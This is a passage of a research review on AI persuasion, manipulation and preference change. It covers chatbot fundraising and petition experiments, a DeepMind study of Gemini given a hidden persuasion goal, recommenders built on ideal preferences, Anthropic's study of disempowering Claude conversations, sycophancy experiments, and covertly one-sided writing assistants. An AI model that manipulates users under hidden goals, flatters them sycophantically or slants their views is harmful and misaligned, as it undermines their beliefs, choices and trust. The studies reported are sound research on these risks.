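Having the opportunity to sign can't be the whole explanation, because supporters in the control group could sign the same petition in the same way, and fewer of them did. The conversation may have brought the issue to the front of a supporter's mind, while people in the control group had been thinking about recycling. It may have given her a new wish to take part in the campaign, which would be a preference change even though her view of the law stayed the same. Or it may have put her under pressure. Step-by-step commitments work by making a refusal feel inconsistent with what the person has just said, and a signature obtained that way is weak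 evidence that she wanted to give it.

The 7-point ratings can't separate these explanations because they measure opinions of the petition and the organization. Asking participants how much they wanted to campaign would come closer, as would giving them a second chance to act some weeks later, without a chatbot. Participants should then act more often than the control group if the conversation had left them with a lasting wish to take part, but the difference should mostly disappear if the chatbot had only reminded or pressured them.

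### Raising money against professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) offered such a second chance in a later set of experiments, though with donations rather than petitions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for cash prizes. Participants had a text conversation with either the AI or a canvasser, without being told which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

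Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The share who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher.

The AI persuaded some people to donate who would have given a canvasser nothing, so the two groups of donors are not comparable, even though the researchers assigned the conversations at random. If these additional donors gave less than the rest, the 12.9 pence difference in average gifts is too low an estimate of how much more the AI got from people who would have donated either way; if they gave more, it is too high.

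In a separate experiment, the AI had also changed opinions on political issues more than the firm's canvassers did, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. The AI therefore did better than the canvassers on both attitudes and behavior. This suggests that attitude studies may be a reasonable guide to large differences in persuasiveness, such as the one between an AI and a human, even if they are a poor guide to small differences between prompts.

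But this is a single comparison, and two persuaders would rank in the same order on both measures half the time by chance. The AI also used different prompts in the two contests. For opinions, it supplied information about the issue. For donations, it explained what a gift would achieve. The researchers chose this approach because it had been effective for behavior in the petition experiments, rather than assuming that the best prompt for changing opinions would also raise the most money. The size of the gifts also doesn't show whether donors had come to think better of Save the Children.

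The prompt's success suggests that facts can move people to act when the facts are about the action itself, but participants' ratings of their conversations make it hard to be sure. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The biggest gap was in helping them plan how to act, which the AI had not been prompted to do. Some participants may have rated the AI highly on every technique because it had convinced them.

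In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. They had not preregistered this follow-up. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. The AI's advantage over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting difference remains possible. These results are more consistent with a temporary push to give than with a lasting preference for giving to the charity. However, the AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, so the fading was not specific to donations.

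The original gifts were not undone when the effect faded. A donation has already been spent, and a name stays on a petition, even if the person's opinion returns to what it was within months. Behavior can therefore have consequences that outlast the preference behind it, or that occur even when there was little preference to begin with.

### When belief decides which petition a person sees

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also measured both belief and behavior, but with a design that links the two. It tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments or health supplements. Participants gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction.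 The control group read cards that argued for one side.

The researchers turned these positions into two yes-or-no outcomes. A belief counted as "strengthened" if someone who began on the model's side, or exactly in the middle, moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. It counted as "flipped" if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. These cutoffs discard a lot of information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 10 to 45 counts as no change.

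Each topic also had two measures of behavior. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to talk to an adviser, and the other involved the participant's bonus money. The table compares people who read the cards with people who talked to a model told to use manipulative techniques. The percentages come from the published counts.

| Subject | Flipped belief, among those who began on the other side | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
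|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% → 49% | signed petition: 34% → 40% | donated: 12% → 15% |
| Investments | 35% → 65% | asked for an adviser: 17% → 20% | invested bonus: 52% → 62% |
| Health supplements | 46% → 55% | asked for an adviser: 20% → 21% | paid for a trial: 10% → 11% |

Beliefs changed on all three topics, but only two of the six behaviors, signing the petition and investing the bonus, showed a statistically significant increase. In the investment conversations, people became more willing to invest their bonus in their chosen strategy but not significantly more likely to ask for an adviser. These two actions may not reflect the same attitude, since a person might ask for an adviser because she is committed to her plan or because she has doubts about it.

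The policy results are not a sound test of whether attitudes and behavior go together, because participants only saw a petition that agreed with their final position. The researchers measured whether participants signed a petition that matched the model's goal. A woman who still opposed the policy after the model had argued for it saw a petition against it, so she could not sign one in favor unless she changed sides. Donations worked the same way and went to advocacy groups that the researchers had invented. In the UK petition experiments, by contrast, the petition did not depend on people's opinions, so opinion and action could differ.

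Akbulut and colleagues also compared two versions of the model with the same hidden goal. One was instructed to use techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt, and the other was not. In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or donated. The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. By that definition, one person could be manipulated through fear and another persuaded by considering arguments, yet both could reach the same opinion and sign the same petition. Measuring opinions and signatures would not distinguish the two cases, but people asked whether they endorse the change in their opinion might well care how it happened.

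Participants' ratings of the conversation would not have revealed it either. In the policy conversations, they rated the two versions almost equally helpful, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5. They scored them 3.50 and 3.70 for being balanced and objective, above the middle of the scale, although both versions had been told to argue for one side. Participants gave these ratings before they knew about the hidden goal.

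They learned of it in a debriefing with a video, written information and a compulsory comprehension quiz. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also debriefed their participants. Neither paper describes asking people afterwards whether they stood by their new opinion or their signature, or whether they approved of how the chatbot had obtained it. The debriefing would have been a good time to ask, because participants then had the relevant information, though learning of the influence can itself change the belief.

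## Recommendations built on clicks or on ideal preferences

The chatbot experiments measured what people thought and did after a conversation, but not whether they approved of it. Researchers can ask about approval in advance, by finding out what a person would like to want before a system shows her anything. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) call this her ideal preference, and they call what draws her in practice her actual preference. She might ideally want even-handed political reporting but be drawn to sensational opinion pieces. In an early direct test of the idea, the researchers built a recommender for each kind of preference and compared the two in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people.

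### How the two recommenders worked

To train the recommenders, the researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each post, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read the article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict people's actual and ideal ratings for ten articles from their read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42.

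In the main experiment, new participants answered the read-now and save-for-later questions about the 42 posts. The models predicted which of the ten remaining articles each participant would actually most want to read and which they would ideally most want to read. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive the first article, the second or a random one. The ideal-preference recommender was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the actual-preference recommender was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal.

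Neither recommender learned from clicks. The actual-preference one learned from survey answers, so it is only a proxy for an engagement-based algorithm. The experiment's main behavioral measure was a single choice between reading the recommended article, which counted as a click, and letting the researchers draw one at random from a set of ten. Participants had to read one or the other.

Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the two groups' reactions are comparable. This is unlike the average gifts in the fundraising experiment, where the AI and the canvassers had persuaded different people to donate.

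### Fewer clicks, less enjoyment and higher considered ratings

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles. All the differences in the table are statistically significant. The figures are averages on 7-point scales, except in the first and last rows.

| Outcome | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article | Difference |
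|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% | −12 points |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.50 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 | +0.69 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.71 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.39 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.57 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.18 |
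| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +$0.35 |

If the two groups were about the same size, the published test statistics imply a gain of about 0.37 standard deviations in feeling better off, a loss of about 0.26 in enjoyment and a drop of about 0.24 in clicks. The share of people who clicked fell from 52% to 40%. Khambatta and colleagues describe this as "somewhat fewer clicks", but a relative drop of nearly a quarter would matter to a company that sells advertising. Six in ten people offered the ideal-preference article chose a random one instead.

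The benefits to the company are less certain. The gains in willingness to pay and in intention to return were only about 0.1 standard deviations each, and nobody had to pay or return. In a pilot study, almost half the participants said they would pay nothing.

The difference between the recommenders is probably larger in this experiment than it would be in an ordinary feed, because the researchers selected the ten articles for the large gap between people's actual and ideal ratings of them. Even so, if the three groups were equal in size, about four in ten people in the two personalized groups would have received the same article from either recommender.

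The comparison was also lopsided, because in the training data the ideal-preference recommender's picks scored 14.8 points higher on ideal preference than the actual-preference recommender's picks, but only 4.4 points lower on actual preference. Participants who got the ideal-preference article were therefore giving up relatively little that they actually wanted. A platform with years of click data could probably predict actual preferences much better, so it might lose more clicks by switching to ideal preferences. Better data on ideals might increase the benefits too, as Khambatta and colleagues expect.

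### What an ideal preference leaves out

A rating of what someone would ideally read is closer to reflective endorsement than a click is, because it depends on which of their desires they approve of. But participants gave these ratings after seeing only a post about each article, and the researchers did not ask them to deliberate. Some may have reported what they thought a sensible person should read.

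The same beliefs could have influenced the outcome ratings. The gap between the two groups in feeling better off was 0.69 before anyone read the article and 0.71 afterwards. People may have accurately predicted what the articles would do for them, or they may have relied both times on a belief that financial advice is good for you and celebrity scandal is not. Researchers would need to measure a later outcome, such as whether readers used the advice, to distinguish between these explanations.

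The bigger limitation for research on preference change is that people state their ideal preferences before exposure, so they aren't judging a change that has already happened. Suppose a woman says she would ideally read more even-handed political reporting, and a recommender supplies it for a year. She may be pleased with how her judgment has developed, or she may regret having lost interest in a cause she used to campaign for. Researchers couldn't tell which from her original rating.

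The experiment's closest measure of preference change was a question about how likely people were to read similar articles in future. The researchers predicted higher scores for actual-preference articles, the only one of their 11 predictions that failed. Among people who refused the recommended article but then had to read it, those given an ideal-preference article scored 0.27 points higher than those given an actual-preference one. Reading the article may have given some of them a taste for that kind of writing. However, the researchers had not predicted this result, and the test for a difference between people who accepted and people who refused was borderline (P = 0.050). The people who refused one kind of article may also have differed from those who refused the other.

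### Tweets that people said they wanted

Real engagement-based ranking produces similar results, at least for politics. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's algorithm in February 2023 with 806 users, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

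Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The algorithm also showed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more tweets whose authors were hostile to the opposing political side (0.24), which may be why people did not want more of its political tweets.

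Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers, kept the top ten and broke ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same, and the simulated feed did not differ significantly from the algorithm's in how it made readers feel about either side.

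People's considered wishes can therefore be partisan too. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that people may favor their own political side partly by choice, not just from an impulse that algorithms exploit.

They also caution that their pool of tweets was very small, and that the engagement algorithm had selected about half of it. Users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. Many tweets had the same score because users chose from only three answers, so the results also depend on how ties are broken. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward either side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. The audit covered a single moment,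 so it can't show how people's wishes would change after months with such a feed.

A feed can be ranked by both stated preferences and engagement. Kim and colleagues, who had young American adults design feeds for imagined users, see ranking by stated preference as a complement to engagement-based ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts can improve user retention.

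### Choices as a guide to preferences about risk

People's words aren't always closer to what they want than their choices are, and asking people at length doesn't guarantee a better feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes to a baseline feed 40% of the time, and preferred the baseline 38% of the time. Those who had been interviewed had stronger preferences in both directions, so the near-tie may hide large gains for some people and large losses for others.

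Part of the trouble is that people find it hard to put their preferences into words, as Ellis and Huang found when they compared written instructions with example choices. About 270 participants made 13 choices between gambles with different prizes and probabilities, and wrote instructions describing their preferences. One AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, saw only the choices, and another saw only the instructions. Each agent then predicted the person's choices in a new set of gambles. Participants knew that Claude would help determine their payment, so they had a reason to describe their preferences well.

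The agent that saw choices predicted 74% of the new decisions correctly, and the agent that read instructions predicted 71%. Accuracy was 65% with no information about the person. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent using them reached 73%. This suggests that the lower accuracy with people's own instructions came from what they wrote rather than the written format.

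The choice-based agent was more accurate for 46% of participants, the instruction-based agent was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to decide which agent to rely on. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

The result holds only where people's choices reliably show what they prefer. They probably do with gambles on a screen, where habit has little influence and nothing tempts people to keep going. If Khambatta and colleagues' experiment were also judged by choices, the actual-preference recommender would come out ahead, and its lower ratings for time well spent would not count. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when impatience or a wish to look good makes what people say differ from what they choose, their true preferences may be unclear, which makes it hard to evaluate an agent.

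Even with gambles, the standard is open to dispute. The choice-based agent's advantage was greatest for people whose decisions broke the usual rules of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a safer gamble to a riskier one, but reverse her preference when the chances of winning each are cut by the same proportion. The agent's lead was about six points larger among people who showed four such patterns than among those who showed none. These reversals may reflect real tastes, in which case the agent captured those people's preferences better, or they may be mistakes, in which case part of its advantage came from predicting mistakes.

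Examples can also help people state what they want. *Compass* (2026), a paper on aligning social media feeds, notes that people struggle to communicate their preferences accurately, even when a language model can interpret their descriptions. The paper adds that some researchers therefore have people refer to concrete posts. A person could deliberately pick a few posts, which would give a recommender the detail that choices provide, with less influence from habit than if it treated every past click as a wish.

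### What general priorities predict about chatbot ratings

Preferences about chatbots show another limit of stated wishes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* analyzes PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length was not one of the seven qualities, but it had the strongest association with ratings of any text feature the researchers measured. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

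Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tested whether information about a person helps predict which of two answers she will rate higher. A model with no information about her priorities or past ratings was right for 65.8% of pairs. They tried four ways of adding her stated priorities, and none detectably improved the predictions. Adding written feedback from her other conversations, such as a request for shorter answers, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Switching to a better general model, still with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

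Learning from a person's past ratings did no better, so this result does not favor revealed behavior. When the model estimated a person's weights from her other conversations, its accuracy fell by 0.02 points. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate any individual's tastes well. The seven priorities may therefore describe something real about a person but be of little use for picking her next answer.

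Chen and colleagues also warn that their text measures often failed to capture the qualities people had in mind. The count of numbers and names in an answer, for instance, had little relation to whether readers found it factual. The ratings they tried to predict measured approval in the moment, which people may later regret.

### When more clicks do not mean a new preference

The actual-preference recommender got 12 more clicks per 100 people than the ideal-preference one, but the people who used it felt less well off and thought their time less well spent. It would have seemed the better recommender if only clicks had been measured. Clicks can therefore rise while considered satisfaction falls, and neither result shows that anyone's preferences have changed. Each participant in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment saw only one recommendation, and the two groups clicked at different rates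 because they were offered different articles.

To detect preference change, researchers would have to give both groups the same options after a longer period of exposure. They could randomly assign people to one of the two recommenders for three months, then show everyone the same new articles and repeat the actual and ideal questions. If people from the actual-preference feed now choose more scandal stories than the other group, the feed has changed what draws them. If the two groups' ideal ratings are still the same, the feed has drawn people more strongly to stories they do not want to be drawn to.

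If people's ideal ratings of scandal stories have risen too, the result is harder to interpret. The gap between what they want and what they would like to want may have closed, and they may feel their time is better spent. They may have discovered they had been too snobbish about gossip, or the feed may have lowered their standards. Researchers could use ideal ratings from before the experiment to measure how far people's ideals had moved, but not to tell whether those people would approve of the change.

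## Claude conversations, measured by approval ratings and later regret

In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people rated a recommended article right after reading it. Chatbot companies collect the same kind of immediate approval on a much larger scale, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to an answer. But a user who likes an answer may still regret acting on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for both approval and regret in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

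The main sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. The researchers also analyzed 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level. This is a lenient test because a rating of "moderate" passes when a human chose "mild", and the main results depend on the distinction between those two levels.

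### Potential and actualized distortion

Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse placed to run her own life:

- Reality distortion means that her beliefs become less accurate.
- Value judgment distortion means that her judgments about what is right or important stop reflecting her own values.
- Action distortion means that she acts, or lets Claude act for her, in ways that conflict with her values.

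Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might mislead her about whether she is suited to other work, or lead her to put pay and titles above the creative fulfillment she cares about. It might also write a cover letter that leaves out her real motives, and she might send it unchanged.

Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, and so could override the patient's wishes even if that never happens. Signs of potential value distortion include a user repeatedly asking "am I wrong?" and Claude giving confident verdicts. Signs of potential action distortion include a user handing over personal decisions. Writing a student's ethics paper counts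 as mild potential for action distortion, but writing a science paper doesn't count, because the subject doesn't involve values. These criteria measure a behavior, how much people delegate, rather than whether their preferences have changed.

Distortion is "actualized" if the transcript contains evidence that it happened. The table gives the results for the main sample, with counts of actualized cases calculated from the published percentages.

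| Kind of distortion | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Evidence required for "actualized" | Actualized cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 7,200 | The user voices stronger belief in something false, acts on it, or regrets having believed it | 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) |
| Value judgment | 7,883 | The user adopts a value from Claude and later regrets or disavows it | None |
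| Action | 13,172 | The user acts because of Claude and later regrets it | 0.018% of all conversations (about 270) |

### How users rated these conversations

Overall, 79.8% of ratings were positive. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of positive ratings. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below 79.8% when value or action distortion had occurred.

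Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users perceive such conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. On that reading, people like being told what to think or do until they experience the results, and they continue to like it if they never discover that they were misled. Such a gap may well exist, but the rules for classifying conversations would produce much of this pattern even without it.

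Value and action distortion count as actualized only if the user expresses regret, discomfort or disavowal. Reality distortion has no such requirement, and can count as actualized when a user writes that Claude has completely changed how she understands something, as long as her new belief is false. The researchers classified the part of the conversation before the rated message, so users in the value and action cases had already complained when they gave their ratings, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

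Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude drafted for them. Ninety are pleased and give a thumbs up, while ten regret it and give a thumbs down. The rule counts only the ten, so the approval rate for actualized action distortion is 0%. Counting everyone who sent Claude's words as their own would make the rate 90%, which is above the baseline. A fair comparison of the three kinds of distortion requires applying the same rule to each.

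Some of the regret may also be about bad luck. A woman who sends her ex-boyfriend a message written by Claude will probably regret it if he blocks her and not if he replies warmly, though she relied on Claude equally in both cases. The rules exclude people who made an informed choice that turned out badly, but one of their examples of regret linked to Claude is a user who says an email Claude wrote "backfired", and that user could also have made an informed choice.

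### Changes that nobody regrets

The rules also exclude "genuine moral learning", in which a user thinks over Claude's perspective and feels that her new view represents her values. Signs of this include relief, clarity and a sense of ownership, such as saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". Allowing for learning is reasonable, since people often change their values through conversation. But successful influence can produce the same signs, and people sometimes endorse on reflection an attitude that someone else planted.

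Suppose a woman spends 60 messages asking Claude about her partner. Claude calls him manipulative and tells her to put her independence first. She leaves him, and a year later she values independence more than she used to and is glad of it. She may have discovered what matters to her or adopted Claude's priorities, but under the rules neither would count as distortion. She endorses the result, but whether she would also endorse how she changed might depend on whether she had considered that Claude heard only her side of the story.

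The cases of reality distortion show why a lack of regret is weak evidence that a change was sound. One summary covers about 50 conversations in which people came to believe such things as elaborate conspiracy theories. Some of them ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret, so counting only expressions of regret would have missed them. The researchers could identify these cases because a belief can be false whatever the believer thinks of it. Values have no comparable outside standard, so the study uses regret instead.

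Even for beliefs, the standard was Opus's judgment of what was true, based on one person's account. Potential reality distortion most often concerned what someone else thought or felt, which is rarely possible to establish from a transcript.

The study also counts regret only if it appears in the same conversation. Suppose 1,000 people have taken on a value from Claude that they would reject on reflection. Half of them notice, a fifth of those return to the conversation, half of those mention their regret, and half of those blame Claude. The study would count 25 people. These proportions are invented, but Sharma and colleagues give the same reasons for calling their figures a likely lower bound.

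Regret over an action also tends to come sooner than regret over a change in values, so the study would find more action distortion than value distortion even if the two were equally common. A man who sends a message drafted by Claude may get an angry reply within the hour, while the chat is still open. Someone whose priorities have shifted may not notice for years, as the researchers point out about people who gradually lose themselves in a relationship.

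Among conversations with at least moderate potential, actualized distortion was more common when users were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. These users may be easier to influence. They may also be more likely to come back and tell Claude how things turned out, which would make their regret easier to detect.

### Why value distortion has a rating but no cases

The researchers found no actualized value distortion in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December, but they could report how users rated it because the ratings came from a different set of interactions. That set covers 14 months, and people are more likely to rate a conversation that went unusually well or badly. In August 2025, about 1% of rated interactions contained actualized reality distortion, roughly 20 times the share in the December sample.

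When a sample of n conversations contains no cases of value distortion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or 2 per million for 1.5 million conversations. If value distortion were also 20 times as common among rated interactions, a rough upper limit would be 23 cases among the 563,612.

Sharma and colleagues don't say how many conversations their low rating is based on. There are so few that a handful of misclassified ones could change it considerably. The rule would lower the rating regardless of the number of conversations.

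### Limits of the ratings

The higher ratings for conversations with potential for distortion do not have regret built into them, but they are hard to interpret because users chose whether to give a rating, and those who did may differ from those who didn't.

Timing may also have raised the ratings. The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025, so more of them come from months when ratings were higher overall. From June 2025 on, about 83% of all ratings were positive, compared with 79.8% for the whole period. Timing alone could therefore put these conversations as much as three points above the baseline. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, but they would need to compare ratings within each month to rule out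 timing.

There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether a woman who left her partner after Claude criticized him would have left anyway, or how she would have rated a more cautious answer.

In months when mental health made up a larger share of the rated Claude interactions, more of the mental health conversations had potential for distortion, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. Any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated, whatever the cause, so these figures don't establish a revealed preference, with people bringing Claude more of their personal problems as it became more willing to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues add that the pattern could appear even if users disliked disempowering answers on every subject, as long as they disliked them least on the subjects that were growing.

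The ratings may also be a good guide to what people want. The researchers suggest that the results may partly reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since children appropriately defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority. An exhausted person might be glad, even on reflection, that somebody else made a decision for her. Neither a thumbs up nor the absence of regret can distinguish her from someone who would object if they saw how much they had handed over. Interviewing users and following them across several conversations, as the researchers recommend, would help tell the two apart.

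### Sycophantic advice in randomized experiments

Experiments can supply the missing comparison by giving similar people different answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this to study sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users excessively. Sycophancy was also the most common source of potential reality distortion in the Claude conversations.

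The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior 51% of the time.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model that either endorsed or disapproved of users' actions. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on 7-point scales. All the differences are statistically significant.

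| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

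A developer who chose between the two models by their ratings would pick the sycophantic one, which also made people more sure of themselves and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Similarly, people in the Google DeepMind study gave a chatbot fairly high scores for balance even though it was arguing for one side.

The second experiment also showed that ratings can change without a corresponding change in influence. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposedly human reply 0.64 points higher for quality, but who they thought had written it made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

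Willingness to apologize is a stated intention, and the experiments did not track whether people went on to apologize. The closest measure of behavior was a letter to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism, so they can't show how much preference change sycophancy caused relative to no advice. The sycophantic model may have made people more certain, the critical one may have made them less certain, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies as a baseline, but participants often took them as approval.

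It is also unclear whether the change was for the worse in every case. The forum had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Cheng and colleagues treat a lower willingness to make amends as a harm by their own standard, not the participants'. Regret is a flawed measure too, but it is based on the judgment of the person whose mind changed.

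### What a preference model rewards

Developers commonly train a separate model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot on its scores rather than directly on each thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers gives high scores to answers that take over a user's judgment.

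The researchers had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a user asking the model, for instance, to confirm a belief or make a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 then judged whether each answer was disempowering. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer that the preference model scored highest out of N, and checked how often the picked answers were disempowering as N increased. A larger N simulates stronger training on the preference model's scores.

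If a fraction s of the answers to a prompt are disempowering, the chance of picking one is

- 1 − (1 − s)^N for a preference model that always favors disempowering answers,
- s^N for one that always avoids them, and
- s for one that is indifferent.

With s = 0.5 and N = 4, these chances are 94%, 6% and 50%. Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one, and choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. Training on its scores would therefore probably leave the problem about the same.

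An average like this can hide strong preferences in both directions. In one published example, a tired user who has a deadline and hasn't eaten asks Claude to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.84 to an answer that told the user exactly what to do and −0.14 to one that gave similar advice but left the decision to the user. The second answer counted as less disempowering, but the user might well have preferred the first, even on reflection.

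The example also shows a weakness in the test. The two answers differ more in whether they add a phrase such as "you know your body" than in their advice, and the researchers found that the grader sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason. They also wrote the prompts to provoke disempowering answers, so the results may not hold for ordinary use. And because Anthropic trained this preference model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, the test doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on raw thumbs-up ratings. Thumbs-up ratings favored conversations with potential for distortion more clearly than the preference model did.

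Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. In a later analysis, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It created training examples from the situations where this happened most, and the rate in relationship guidance fell by half from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. This rate measures only Claude's answers, so it can't show whether people who got the new advice still stood by their decisions months later.

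## Whether people keep an induced attitude after learning of it or reasoning about it

Sharma and colleagues could count regret only when Claude users expressed it in the same conversation. In an experiment, researchers can tell people that a system influenced them, and how, then ask for their opinion again. Telling them this gives them some of the information they need for reflective endorsement. Researchers have tried such disclosures with biased writing assistants, chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories and chatbots that pursue hidden goals.

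Giving reasons is another part of reflection. In choice blindness experiments, researchers ask people to explain answers they never gave, to see whether explaining an attitude reveals it or helps create it.

### Writing assistants that favor one side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest used an editor in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept suggestions word by word. Hidden instructions made the model praise social media for about half of these people and criticize it for the others.

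Everyone then took an opinion survey. Of those who had received favorable suggestions, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. On the full answer scale, the favorable suggestions shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical ones shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. The whole task took about six minutes on average.

Most participants did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided. Among those whose view the assistant supported, 10% called it unbalanced and 34% said it had inspired or changed their argument. Among those whose view it contradicted, the figures were 30% and about 20%.

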